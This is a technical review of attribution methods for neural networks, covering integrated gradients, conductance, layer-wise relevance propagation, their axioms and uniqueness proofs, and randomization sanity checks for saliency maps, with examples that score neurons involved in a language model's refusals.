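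The original axioms are about a network's inputs, such as pixels. They also apply to neurons if we treat a layer's activations as the inputs to the rest of the network. Below, $F$ is the output under study, such as the logit of a refusal, and $x$ is the list of inputs. The baseline $x'$ is a list of input values that represents the absence of a signal, and $A_i(x,x',F)$ is the score of input $i$.

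### Six axioms

Sensitivity requires a nonzero score wherever a difference in one input changed the output. If $x$ and $x'$ differ only in input $i$, then

$$F(x)\neq F(x')\;\Rightarrow\;A_i(x,x',F)\neq 0$$

The plain gradient fails this test. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example $F(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat after that. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. The output of a model that is nearly certain to refuse is similarly flat, which is why SNIP underestimated the effects in the three-neuron example.

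The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any input that $F$ does not depend on:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}=0\ \text{everywhere}\;\Rightarrow\;A_i(x,x',F)=0$$

If $F=3x_1$, then $x_2$ must score zero even when its value is 100. Raw activation breaks this rule, because a neuron can be highly active while its write vector is zero.

Implementation invariance requires the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function:

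$$F(z)=G(z)\ \text{for every}\ z\;\Rightarrow\;A_i(x,x',F)=A_i(x,x',G)$$

For example, $x_1$ must get the same score in a network that computes $2x_1$ in one step as in a network that computes $x_1+x_1$. Training can produce either network, depending on the random initial weights.

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in the output:

$$\sum_i A_i(x,x',F)=F(x)-F(x')$$

With $F=2x_1+3x_2$, both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros, scores of 2 and 3 add up to the output of 5.

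Under linearity, the scores for a weighted sum of two outputs are the weighted sums of their scores:

$$H=bF+cG\;\Rightarrow\;A_i(x,x',H)=b\,A_i(x,x',F)+c\,A_i(x,x',G)$$

If a neuron scores 2 for the logit of "Sorry" and 0.5 for the logit of "Sure", it must score 1.5 for the difference between the two logits.

Symmetry applies when exchanging inputs $i$ and $j$ never changes $F$. If they also have equal values and equal baselines, they must score the same:

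$$x_i=x_j,\quad x'_i=x'_j\;\Rightarrow\;A_i(x,x',F)=A_j(x,x',F)$$

In a model that applies a sigmoid to $x_1+x_2$, two inputs of 1 with baselines of 0 therefore share the credit equally.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) comes from asking how the output changes on the way from the baseline to the input. Let the input move along a straight line, $\gamma(t)=x'+t(x-x')$, as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. By the chain rule,

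$$\frac{d}{dt}F(\gamma(t))=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))$$

Integrating the left side over $t$ gives $F(x)-F(x')$. The right side becomes a sum with one term for each input, and IG takes those terms as the scores:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt$$

Completeness therefore holds by construction. In the plateau example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

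The other axioms also follow from the formula. An input that $F$ does not depend on scores zero, because its partial derivative is zero everywhere on the line. The score for a weighted sum of functions is the weighted sum of their scores, because derivatives combine in the same way. Networks that compute the same $F$ get the same scores, because the formula uses only the gradients of $F$. These gradients must exist along almost all of the line. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an example where they don't. On the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, neither partial derivative of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ exists anywhere, because the two inputs are always tied.

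In practice, one adds up gradients at points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent of $F(x)-F(x')$, and they advise checking this each time.

### Conductance: extending IG to neurons

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended IG to hidden units by tracing how much of each input's score flows through a given neuron. They call the total the neuron's conductance. For a neuron with activation $a_j$,

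$$\mathrm{Cond}_j(x)=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The main alternative to conductance was internal influence, which keeps only $\int_0^1 \partial F/\partial a_j\,dt$. This measures how strongly the output responds to the neuron but leaves out how far and in which direction the neuron's activation moved. Suppose a network's only neuron computes $a=-x$ and the output equals $a$. When the input goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. Internal influence gives the neuron +1, and conductance gives it −1.

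Multiplying the gradient by the activation has a different problem, which is that it can overstate a neuron's contribution. In an adaptation of another of their examples, the output is $\max(a-1,0)$ and the activation $a$ is 1.1. The output is then 0.1, but gradient times activation gives 1.1. Conductance gives 0.1 because it counts the gradient only between 1 and 1.1, where it is nonzero.

Conductance was slow to compute as first written. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a simpler form by moving the sum inside the integral. At each point $t$, the sum of $(x_i-x'_i)\,\partial a_j/\partial x_i$ over the inputs is the rate at which the neuron's activation changes, so

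$$\mathrm{Cond}_j(x)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{da_j}{dt}\,dt$$

This has the form of IG on the hidden layer, except that the path is the curve the activations trace as the input moves in a straight line. A program now needs one gradient per step, which it multiplies by the change in activation since the previous step.

The conductances of a layer add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, but only if everything the output depends on passes through that layer. In a transformer it does not, because the residual stream carries information past each feed-forward block. Let $r'$ be the stream that enters the block, and let $\nabla_rF$ be the gradient with respect to the stream just after it. Summing over tokens,

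$$F(x)-F(x')=\int_0^1\nabla_rF\cdot\frac{dr'}{dt}\,dt+\sum_j\int_0^1(\nabla_rF\cdot d_j)\,\frac{da_j}{dt}\,dt$$

The block's neurons account only for the sum over $j$. If their conductances are small, most of the change may have reached the output through the residual stream.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output and works backwards. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define it by a conservation rule. Each layer's relevance scores must add up to the same total, the output itself:

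$$F(x)=\sum_k R_k^{(l+1)}=\sum_i R_i^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

Many ways of passing relevance back satisfy this rule. The basic one divides the relevance of unit $k$ in proportion to what each unit $i$ below contributed to it:

$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

If unit $k$ has a relevance of 6 and two units contributed 4 and −1 to it, those units receive relevances of 8 and −2. In a linear network without constant terms, each input's relevance equals the effect of removing it.

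Bach and colleagues themselves show that conservation alone does not guarantee meaningful scores. Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −2 to a linear classifier, for an output of 3. A rule that divides the 3 in proportion to the sizes 5 and 2 gives scores of about 2.14 and 0.86. These add up to 3, but the second input gets a positive score even though it lowered the output. Completeness has the same weakness because it constrains only the total.

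LRP also breaks implementation invariance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a rule that splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors. Its example is 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If one network multiplies 2 and 3 first, the rule gives 2, 3 and 4 relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If another network multiplies 3 and 4 first, the relevances are 12, 6 and 6. In both networks, setting any one number to zero lowers the output by 24, and IG from a baseline of zeros gives each number 8.

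In a gated feed-forward block, each neuron's activation is the product of a gate value and an up-projection value. An attribution method can split the neuron's relevance equally between the two, or treat the gate as a constant and pass all the relevance through the up-projection. The choice changes the scores of neurons in earlier layers but not the score of that neuron.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) found that attention and normalization both break conservation when gradients are multiplied by inputs, and restored it by treating attention weights and normalization factors as constants. Some later rules do not conserve relevance. In vision transformers, *HiLRP* (2026) found that 82 percent of the relevance survives when attention weights are treated as constants, but only 29 percent survives under a rule that also passes relevance through them. The second rule was still better at locating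 objects in images in one of the models.

### Baselines, paths and the uniqueness proof

IG satisfies the axioms for any baseline, but its scores can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. With a black image as the baseline, $x_i-x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so the body of a blackbird can get no credit for the label "blackbird". For neurons, the usual baselines are zero, the average activation, and the activation on harmless prompts. A neuron with an activation of 5 on every prompt can score highly against a baseline of zero but must score zero against its activation on harmless prompts. The baseline therefore largely determines whether a general-purpose neuron counts as a refusal neuron. In a 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and that papers should state them.

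The path is a choice as well. Any path from the baseline to the input yields a complete set of scores, and so does an average over several paths. The Shapley value, from game theory, switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over every possible order. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input $(1,3)$ with a baseline of zeros, IG gives the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, the input that limits it. The Shapley value gives each input one half, because the output rises only once both are switched on, and each is switched on last in half of the orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

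*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) claims that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance together, and that integrated gradients (IG) is the only single-path method that also satisfies symmetry. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) found a gap in the argument for the first claim. The argument relies on a cost-sharing theorem that assumes costs never fall as demands rise and nobody's share is negative. Neither assumption carries over to neural networks, because a network's output can fall as an input rises.

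The theorem's paths are monotone, meaning that no input reverses direction between the baseline and its final value. Without the cost-sharing conditions, paths that reverse also satisfy the four axioms. For $F=x_1x_2$, one such path starts at $(0,0)$, goes once around the unit square through $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ back to $(0,0)$, and then follows the diagonal to $(1,1)$. The loop gives −1 to $x_1$ and +1 to $x_2$, and the diagonal adds 0.5 to each. The resulting scores of −0.5 and 1.5 sum to 1, as completeness requires, but the negative score makes no sense, because $F$ never falls when $x_1$ rises within the square.

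Lundstrom and colleagues repair the proof by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, scores cannot be negative if moving any input from its baseline towards its actual value never lowers $F$. A method satisfies this axiom together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom exactly when it is an average over monotone paths. Conductance may not be such an average, because a neuron's activation can rise and then fall while the input moves in a straight line.

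The second half of the argument had a gap too, which Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021. Symmetry only constrains inputs with equal values and equal baselines, so a path can be straight in those cases and curved in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap by requiring that scores do not depend on units of measurement. If $T$ converts input $i$ to new units, $x_i\mapsto cx_i+d$ with $c\neq 0$, then

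$$A(x,x',F)=A\big(T(x),T(x'),F\circ T^{-1}\big)$$

Affine scale invariance requires that converting an input's units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leave every score unchanged. Integrated gradients (IG) is the only symmetric method using a single monotone path that satisfies this axiom. Researchers have also proved that IG is unique under other sets of axioms, but they still consider it unlikely that one attribution method is best for every purpose.

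### What no complete and linear score can guarantee

The impossibility theorems concern what a person can infer from a score, not whether the axioms are consistent. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider someone who wants to know how $F$ responds to changes in input $i$ near its present value. With only one input, completeness fixes the score at $F(x)-F(x')$. If both outputs are zero, the score is zero whether $F$ is flat all the way from $x'$ to $x$ or rises to 1 halfway and is falling steeply by the time it reaches $x$.

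Their theorem extends this to any number of inputs. For any behaviour within a chosen range around $x_i$, and for any score whatever, some model has both. Suppose one uses the score to decide whether $F$ is rising or falling in input $i$. Let $p$ be the worst-case probability of a correct verdict among rising models and $q$ the same among falling models. Then

$$p+q\leq 1$$

and tossing a coin already achieves 1.

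The theorem needs two assumptions besides completeness and linearity. The input must be able to vary continuously, with a baseline at least partly outside the range in question. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. The theorem covers the worst case over such a class, which may be far from any trained model, but Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average result for the very simple family $ax^n-x$, where $a$ is random. With a suitable baseline, the sign of any complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope for 25 to 50 percent of these models. The plain gradient, which does not satisfy completeness, gives the right answer for small enough changes because it ignores the baseline.

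IG satisfies both completeness and linearity, so Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) separately shows that scores for individual inputs fail even on very simple functions when inputs are correlated, and recommends scoring groups of inputs instead.

Research on refusal usually asks what happens when a neuron's activation goes all the way to its baseline. The baseline then lies inside the range in question, so the theorem does not apply. But when there are several neurons, completeness still does not guarantee that a neuron's score equals the effect of setting it to baseline. Suppose the output is $\min(1,a_1+a_2)$ and both activations are 1. IG from a baseline of zeros gives each neuron 0.5, yet removing either one alone changes nothing, and removing both lowers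 the output by 1. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the total score matches the effect of removing all the neurons, but the same need not hold for a subset, which is what ablation studies of refusal nearly always remove.

### Changing a neuron's units

Scores that multiply activations by weights were proposed without axioms, but we can still test them against axioms. Strict implementation invariance cannot apply to neurons, since two networks that compute the same function may have no neurons in common. A reasonable weaker requirement is that a neuron should get the same score in two networks that differ only in the scale of its activation.

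Gated feed-forward blocks allow exactly such a change. Multiply neuron $j$'s row in the up matrix by 10 and divide its write vector by 10:

$$a_j^{*}=\mathrm{Swish}(g_j\cdot x)\,(10\,u_j\cdot x)=10\,a_j,\qquad a_j^{*}\,\frac{d_j}{10}=a_j\,d_j$$

On every input, the neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream as before, so the model's behaviour is unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that the exchange is exact, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) states it for a whole block, with a separate factor for each neuron. The factor can also be negative, because a factor of −1 flips the sign of both the activation and the write vector, and the flips cancel. The gate row cannot be rescaled this way because Swish's output is not proportional to its input.

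| Score for neuron $j$ | Up row × 10, write vector ÷ 10 | Both signs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, or activation difference | × 10 | Sign reversed |
| Wanda, summed over the up-projection row | × 10 | Unchanged |
| Wanda, combined over the write vector | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| SNIP | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Write size | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Projection onto the refusal direction | Unchanged | Unchanged |
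| Cosine with the refusal direction | Unchanged | Sign reversed |
| Conductance | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Raw activation fails because rescaling a neuron can move it from the middle of a ranking to the top without changing what the model does. Chen and colleagues' change score, which compares two models, fails in the same way if both models are rescaled identically. SNIP passes because it multiplies a weight by its gradient, and the gradient shrinks tenfold when the weight grows tenfold. The cosine between a neuron's write vector and the refusal direction changes sign under reversal, so its sign can't be interpreted without the sign of the activation. Researchers who rank neurons by the cosine's absolute value avoid this problem.

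Wanda's score, summed over a neuron's row in the up matrix, rises tenfold because each weight does and the inputs stay the same. In the down matrix, the smaller weights and larger activations cancel, so the score does not change. Wei and colleagues ranked weights only within each row, and rescaling a whole row does not change that ranking. The score fails only when someone sums each row to compare neurons. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) proposes a pruning score for ReLU networks whose selections do not depend on the scale of each neuron's weights.

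Trained models probably contain few distortions as large as tenfold, because training usually includes weight decay. This penalty on large weights is smallest when a neuron's up-projection row and write vector have equal length. Still, nothing in training makes a neuron's remaining scale match its importance for refusal.

### Writes that later layers cancel

The projection score passes the test of units but ignores everything after the neuron's own block. Suppose a neuron adds 3 along the refusal direction $\rho$, and a later attention head reads this contribution and adds −3 along the same direction. If the refusal logit $F$ is the final projection onto $\rho$, then

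$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}=(d_j\cdot\rho)-(d_j\cdot\rho)=0$$

Removing the neuron also removes the later head's response to it, so the logit stays the same. The dummy axiom therefore requires a score of zero, but the projection score is still 3. Write size also fails the axiom. SNIP and conductance give zero because their gradients pass through the later head.

Researchers have found something close to this in a real model. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examined a four-layer transformer in which some components remove what earlier ones wrote, perhaps to free space in the residual stream. Direct logit attribution, which projects a component's output onto a token's vector, gave misleading results there. According to *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), later components removed about 90 percent of one attention head's output. A direct score for such a head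 would overstate what remains of its output about tenfold.

The usual remedy is to check the direct scores by intervening. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) used activation patching to measure the total effect of each of the 45 components in the language model Chinchilla with the highest direct effects on multiple-choice answers. These studies concern ordinary predictions, but what a component writes along the refusal direction could be erased in the same way.

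### What projections add up to

The projection score does satisfy completeness, for one particular output. Because a feed-forward block's output is a plain sum over neurons,

$$\sum_j a_j\,(d_j\cdot\rho)=\rho\cdot\sum_j a_j\,d_j=\rho\cdot\mathrm{FFN}(x)$$

The right side is the block's total contribution along the refusal direction. It is linear in the activations, so its gradient is constant, and IG with a baseline of zero activations gives exactly the projection scores. The projection score therefore satisfies every axiom that IG does, provided that $\rho\cdot\mathrm{FFN}(x)$ is the output to explain. Using the average activation on harmless prompts as the baseline gives the contrastive version, $(a_j-a'_j)(d_j\cdot\rho)$.

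The probability of refusing is a different output from the projection. Suppose it equals $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the sum of two neurons' contributions and each contributes 3. The probability is then 99.8 percent. Removing one neuron lowers it by 4.5 percentage points, to 95.3 percent, and removing the other as well lowers it by another 45.3 points, to 50 percent. Each neuron's projection score is 3. IG applied to the probability gives each neuron 24.9 points, half of the total drop. Both sets of scores are complete, but neither shows that removing just one neuron lowers the probability by only 4.5 points. In a real model, normalization, later layers and the many tokens of a reply also affect how the projection relates to refusal.

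### What passing an axiom establishes

Failing an axiom is stronger evidence than passing one. If a score ranks neurons differently when the same model is expressed in different units, the effects of removing those neurons are still identical, so at least one ranking must be wrong about them. Passing an axiom rules out certain faults in the formula but does not show that the output, baseline or path suits the question.

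Scores that satisfy the axioms may not be the best predictors of what interventions do. In an image classifier, Dhamdhere and colleagues compared scores with the effect of removing single filters, which are groups of neurons that share weights. The correlation with that effect was 0.07 for raw activation, 0.79 for conductance, and 0.92 for gradient times activation, which violates completeness. They caution that removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient and so favours gradient times activation.

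The axioms also don't depend on what a network has learned. With random weights, IG scores still add up to the change in the output, and projections still add up to the block's contribution along any chosen direction.

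## Randomization tests for image saliency maps

A score can satisfy every axiom and still look much the same for a trained network as for a random one. Researchers first tested for this problem in image classifiers, where attributions are easy to display. A saliency map is an attribution with one score per pixel, shown as a picture the same size as the input. If a classifier labels a photograph "junco" and the map's bright pixels trace a small bird, most viewers will conclude that the network recognized the bird by its outline.

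The picture alone doesn't support that conclusion. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network or training data. The output looked strikingly like some of the maps. It also traced the object that the network had named, because objects have edges. They also computed two maps for an X-ray of a child's bones, one from a network that estimates age from such images and one from the same architecture with random weights. The two maps were "virtually indistinguishable".

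### Randomizing the weights

A network's weights hold what it has learned, so a map that explains the network's decisions should change when random numbers replace the weights. Adebayo and colleagues recomputed maps after such a replacement and measured how similar the new maps were to the originals. Most of their networks were convolutional, meaning that early layers apply the same small filters to every patch of the image.

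| Method | Calculation | Result with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Last convolutional layer's activations, weighted by average gradients | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times pixel value | Signs change, object stays visible |
| Integrated gradients (IG) | Gradients averaged along a path, times the change in pixel value | Signs change, object stays visible |
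| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times guided backpropagation | Almost no change |

The largest experiment used Inception v3, a classifier that puts the right label among its top five guesses for 93.9 percent of test images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. In cascading randomization, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the output layer, then the block below it as well, and continued down to the input in 17 steps. They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others trained, to find out which layers a map depends on. Both methods gave similar results. They repeated the tests on small networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). Before randomization, these networks had reached 98.7 and 99.2 percent accuracy on the digits.

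Two of the four similarity measures were rank correlations between the pixels' scores, one using the signed scores and the other their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two images patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. As a calibration, the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images were compared with pure noise, and each measure averaged within 0.002 of zero.

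For IG and gradient × input, the signed correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, while the other three similarity measures stayed well above zero. A viewer could still make out the bird in the maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized.

The result for guided backpropagation needs a correction because a bug in the original code kept the maps identical even when early layers were random. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed the bug. In its own tests, which used published software packages, the maps still stayed the same when the last layer was random. Guided backpropagation therefore fails the test for the later layers, which determine the label, but the early layers do affect its maps.

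### Training on shuffled labels

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it differs from a trained network in many ways at once. Adebayo and colleagues also made a narrower comparison, in which they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the same architecture until it predicted more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels correctly. These labels were unrelated to the images, so the network could only memorize them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared this network's saliency maps with those of a normally trained network on the same test images.

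If a saliency map stays the same when the model is retrained on shuffled labels, it can't explain how images relate to labels. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" gives the example of a medical classifier whose explanation of a CT scan doesn't change when the diagnoses are shuffled, which means the explanation didn't depend on the diagnosis.

Gradient maps changed substantially when the network had memorized random labels, and so did SmoothGrad maps, which average the gradient over noisy copies of the image. GradCAM maps broke into disconnected pieces. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In IG and gradient × input maps, mainly the signs changed and the digit stayed clear, so an analyst could easily have mistaken the random-label network's maps for legitimate ones.

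### How the input shows through

IG and gradient × input keep the object visible because both multiply by the input. For a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$ and a black baseline, both give pixel $i$ the score $w_ix_i$. If the weights are random, the gradient map $w$ is white noise, but the product $w_ix_i$ is a noisy copy of the image. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random vectors, with no network involved, and the image's structure still dominated the result.

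Convolution can produce edges even without this multiplication. Consider a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter $w$ across a grey image, passes the results through a ReLU and adds them up. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{p,\,q\,\in\,\{-1,0,1\}}w_{pq}\,a_{i+p,\,j+q}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is on and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform region, the ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge the pattern is mixed, so the gradient there differs from its surroundings and the edge appears in the map. The argument holds for any filter, including a random one.

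### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what guided backpropagation computes in a network with random weights. They begin with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer. Let $y$ be a patch of the image, $w_i$ the filters and $v_i$ the weight from filter $i$'s response at that patch to the chosen class. Up to a constant, the part of the map that covers the patch is

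$$\text{gradient:}\;\sum_{i:\,w_i\cdot y>0}v_i\,w_i\qquad\qquad\text{guided:}\;\sum_{i:\,w_i\cdot y>0}\max(v_i,0)\,w_i$$

Only filters that respond to the patch $y$ enter either sum. Random filters that respond to $y$ have a positive dot product with it, so their average is a multiple of $y$. In the gradient, the weights $v_i$ are positive as often as negative, so this common part cancels and noise remains. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so nothing cancels and the sum reproduces the patch. Together, the patches approximately reproduce the image, regardless of which class the map is supposed to explain.

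For example, take a patch of two pixels, $(1,0)$, and the filters $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Each filter occurs twice, once with an output weight of +1 and once with −1. Only $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ respond to the patch. Their gradient contributions cancel to $(0,0)$, while guided backpropagation keeps the copies with weight +1 and returns $(2,0)$, the patch at double brightness.

The recovery works with realistic numbers of filters because each filter covers few pixels. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand random 3 × 3 × 3 filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. A network without local filters gave a worse picture with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional network gave with 64 filters.

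Training changes the map that guided backpropagation produces but doesn't make it specific to a class. Trained filters respond only to some patches, such as those with edges, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of the classifier VGG-16 and randomized the layers after them, the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby". The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

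### Backward rules that lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in a wider family of methods, which pass relevance backwards by rules of their own instead of using the true gradient. One common rule, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), shares out relevance in proportion to positive contributions only. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. They prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one:

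$$Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n\approx c\,\gamma^{\top},\qquad (c\,\gamma^{\top})\,v=(\gamma^{\top}v)\,c$$

The result is a multiple of the same vector $c$ for any starting relevance $v$ at the output. Researchers rescale maps before displaying them, so the maps look the same for every class.

The convergence can be fast. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60 percent of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40 percent to the other. Relevance of $(1,0)$ at the top becomes $(0.6,0.4)$, then $(0.52,0.48)$, and after four layers $(0.5008,0.4992)$. Starting from $(0,1)$ gives $(0.4992,0.5008)$ after four layers, so the two results differ by less than 0.002 in each unit.

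Sixt and colleagues measured this in real networks by passing two random relevance vectors backwards from the last layer and comparing their directions. The cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified rules. With the positive-only rule, VGG-16 gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. They suggest that few people had noticed this partly because images in the standard datasets usually contain only one object, so using the same map for every class looks right.

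Two methods in their comparison, the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, avoided the problem. The basic LRP rule also passes on negative relevance and, in simple ReLU networks, equals gradient × input. DeepLIFT propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When they removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the rest, which is good evidence that negative relevance prevents convergence. Sarpong and Commey also list failed sanity checks as the characteristic fault of modified backward rules.

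*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps more favourably, as representing the information the network used rather than a score for each pixel. If so, an unchanged map isn't necessarily an error, but its values still can't rank inputs by their effect on a particular output.

### Signs and shared zeros

An early workshop version of the study by Adebayo and colleagues concluded that local explanation methods lack sensitivity to a network's parameters. Two of IG's inventors disputed this conclusion for their method in a short paper, *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), which attributed the high correlations on MNIST to two choices in the analysis.

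About 80 percent of the pixels in an MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, IG gives each of them a score of zero in any network, so any two maps agree on most of the image. Taking absolute values puts all these zeros at the bottom of both rankings. Even if the remaining scores are unrelated, the rank correlation is about 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80 percent are. If the signs are kept, the zeros are in the middle of each ranking, unrelated scores fall on either side, and the correlation is about zero. Sundararajan and Taly found that the signed correlation did drop to 0.0 as they randomized the network.

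They also tried keeping the absolute values and leaving out the black pixels. The correlation then fell sharply once they randomized the output layer, but levelled off at around 0.4. Multiplying an image by two unrelated random vectors gives two maps with an average correlation of 0.424, so 0.4 is about as low as this measure can go for maps that contain the input as a factor.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which followed later that year, reports correlations with and without signs and also finds that the signed one goes to zero. Adebayo and colleagues still object to judging maps by eye, and Sundararajan and Taly accept that displaying attributions needs more care. IG's scores therefore depend on the weights, although a picture of their absolute values can hide this. Neuron rankings don't rely on pictures, but those that use absolute scores, such as SNIP's, also discard the signs.

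### The task as a confounder

On MNIST, a correct map for a random network might also highlight the digit, because the image contains nothing else for the network to respond to. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the task confounds the test. It determines both what the trained network learns and which images the maps are computed on, so the maps for the trained and random networks may agree because of the task rather than the method.

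They designed tasks in which a trained and a random network should respond to different parts of an image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99 percent accuracy. In another, they put two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. In these tasks, the guided backpropagation and plain gradient maps concentrated on the object that mattered and differed visibly from those of a random network.

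This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, but not that its maps depend on the last layer or the chosen class. The result fits the finding of Nie and colleagues that trained filters determine which image patches appear in the maps. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye, despite the warning against this in the paper that introduced the tests. It is harder to answer their more general point that, if both methods pass on well-designed tasks, passing is too weak a requirement to choose between them.

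### Text classifiers

Results for images do not carry over directly to text. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran cascading randomization on Inception and on BERT, a transformer they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They computed IG with and without its usual factor $x_i-x'_i$.

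Leaving out the factor roughly halved the SSIM between the original and randomized maps for images, but it made little difference for text, where the median cosine similarity was close to zero either way. A token's score sums the entries of its vector, where positive and negative terms tend to cancel, and these vectors lack the visible structure of an image. The strong imprint of the input is therefore partly specific to images, and a method that fails on images may well pass on text.

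Kokhlikyan and colleagues also measured infidelity. It disturbs the input slightly by $\delta$ and compares the change in output that the scores $\phi$ predict with the change that occurs:

$$\mathrm{Infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\Big[\big(\delta\cdot\phi-(F(x)-F(x-\delta))\big)^2\Big]$$

For standard IG on Inception, the average infidelity over ten images was 2.8 in the trained network, 0.06 with a random output layer, and more than 12 million once randomization reached lower layers. They attribute the rise to random weights making the network's function less smooth, which makes gradients noisy. Part of the rise may just reflect larger outputs, since infidelity is a squared error in the output's units. For BERT, infidelity stayed below $10^{-16}$ throughout, which they read as a sign of more trustworthy explanations. However, values this small may be mostly rounding error. Even if they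 aren't, a low value for a random network would only mean that the scores describe a random function well.

### Noise and surviving activations

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between the randomization test and a patch-blurring test. On 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how far the prediction fell. It fell further with the patches ranked highest by guided backpropagation and several LRP variants than with those ranked highest by the gradient, gradient × input or IG. In the randomization test, however, guided backpropagation did worse than those last three methods.

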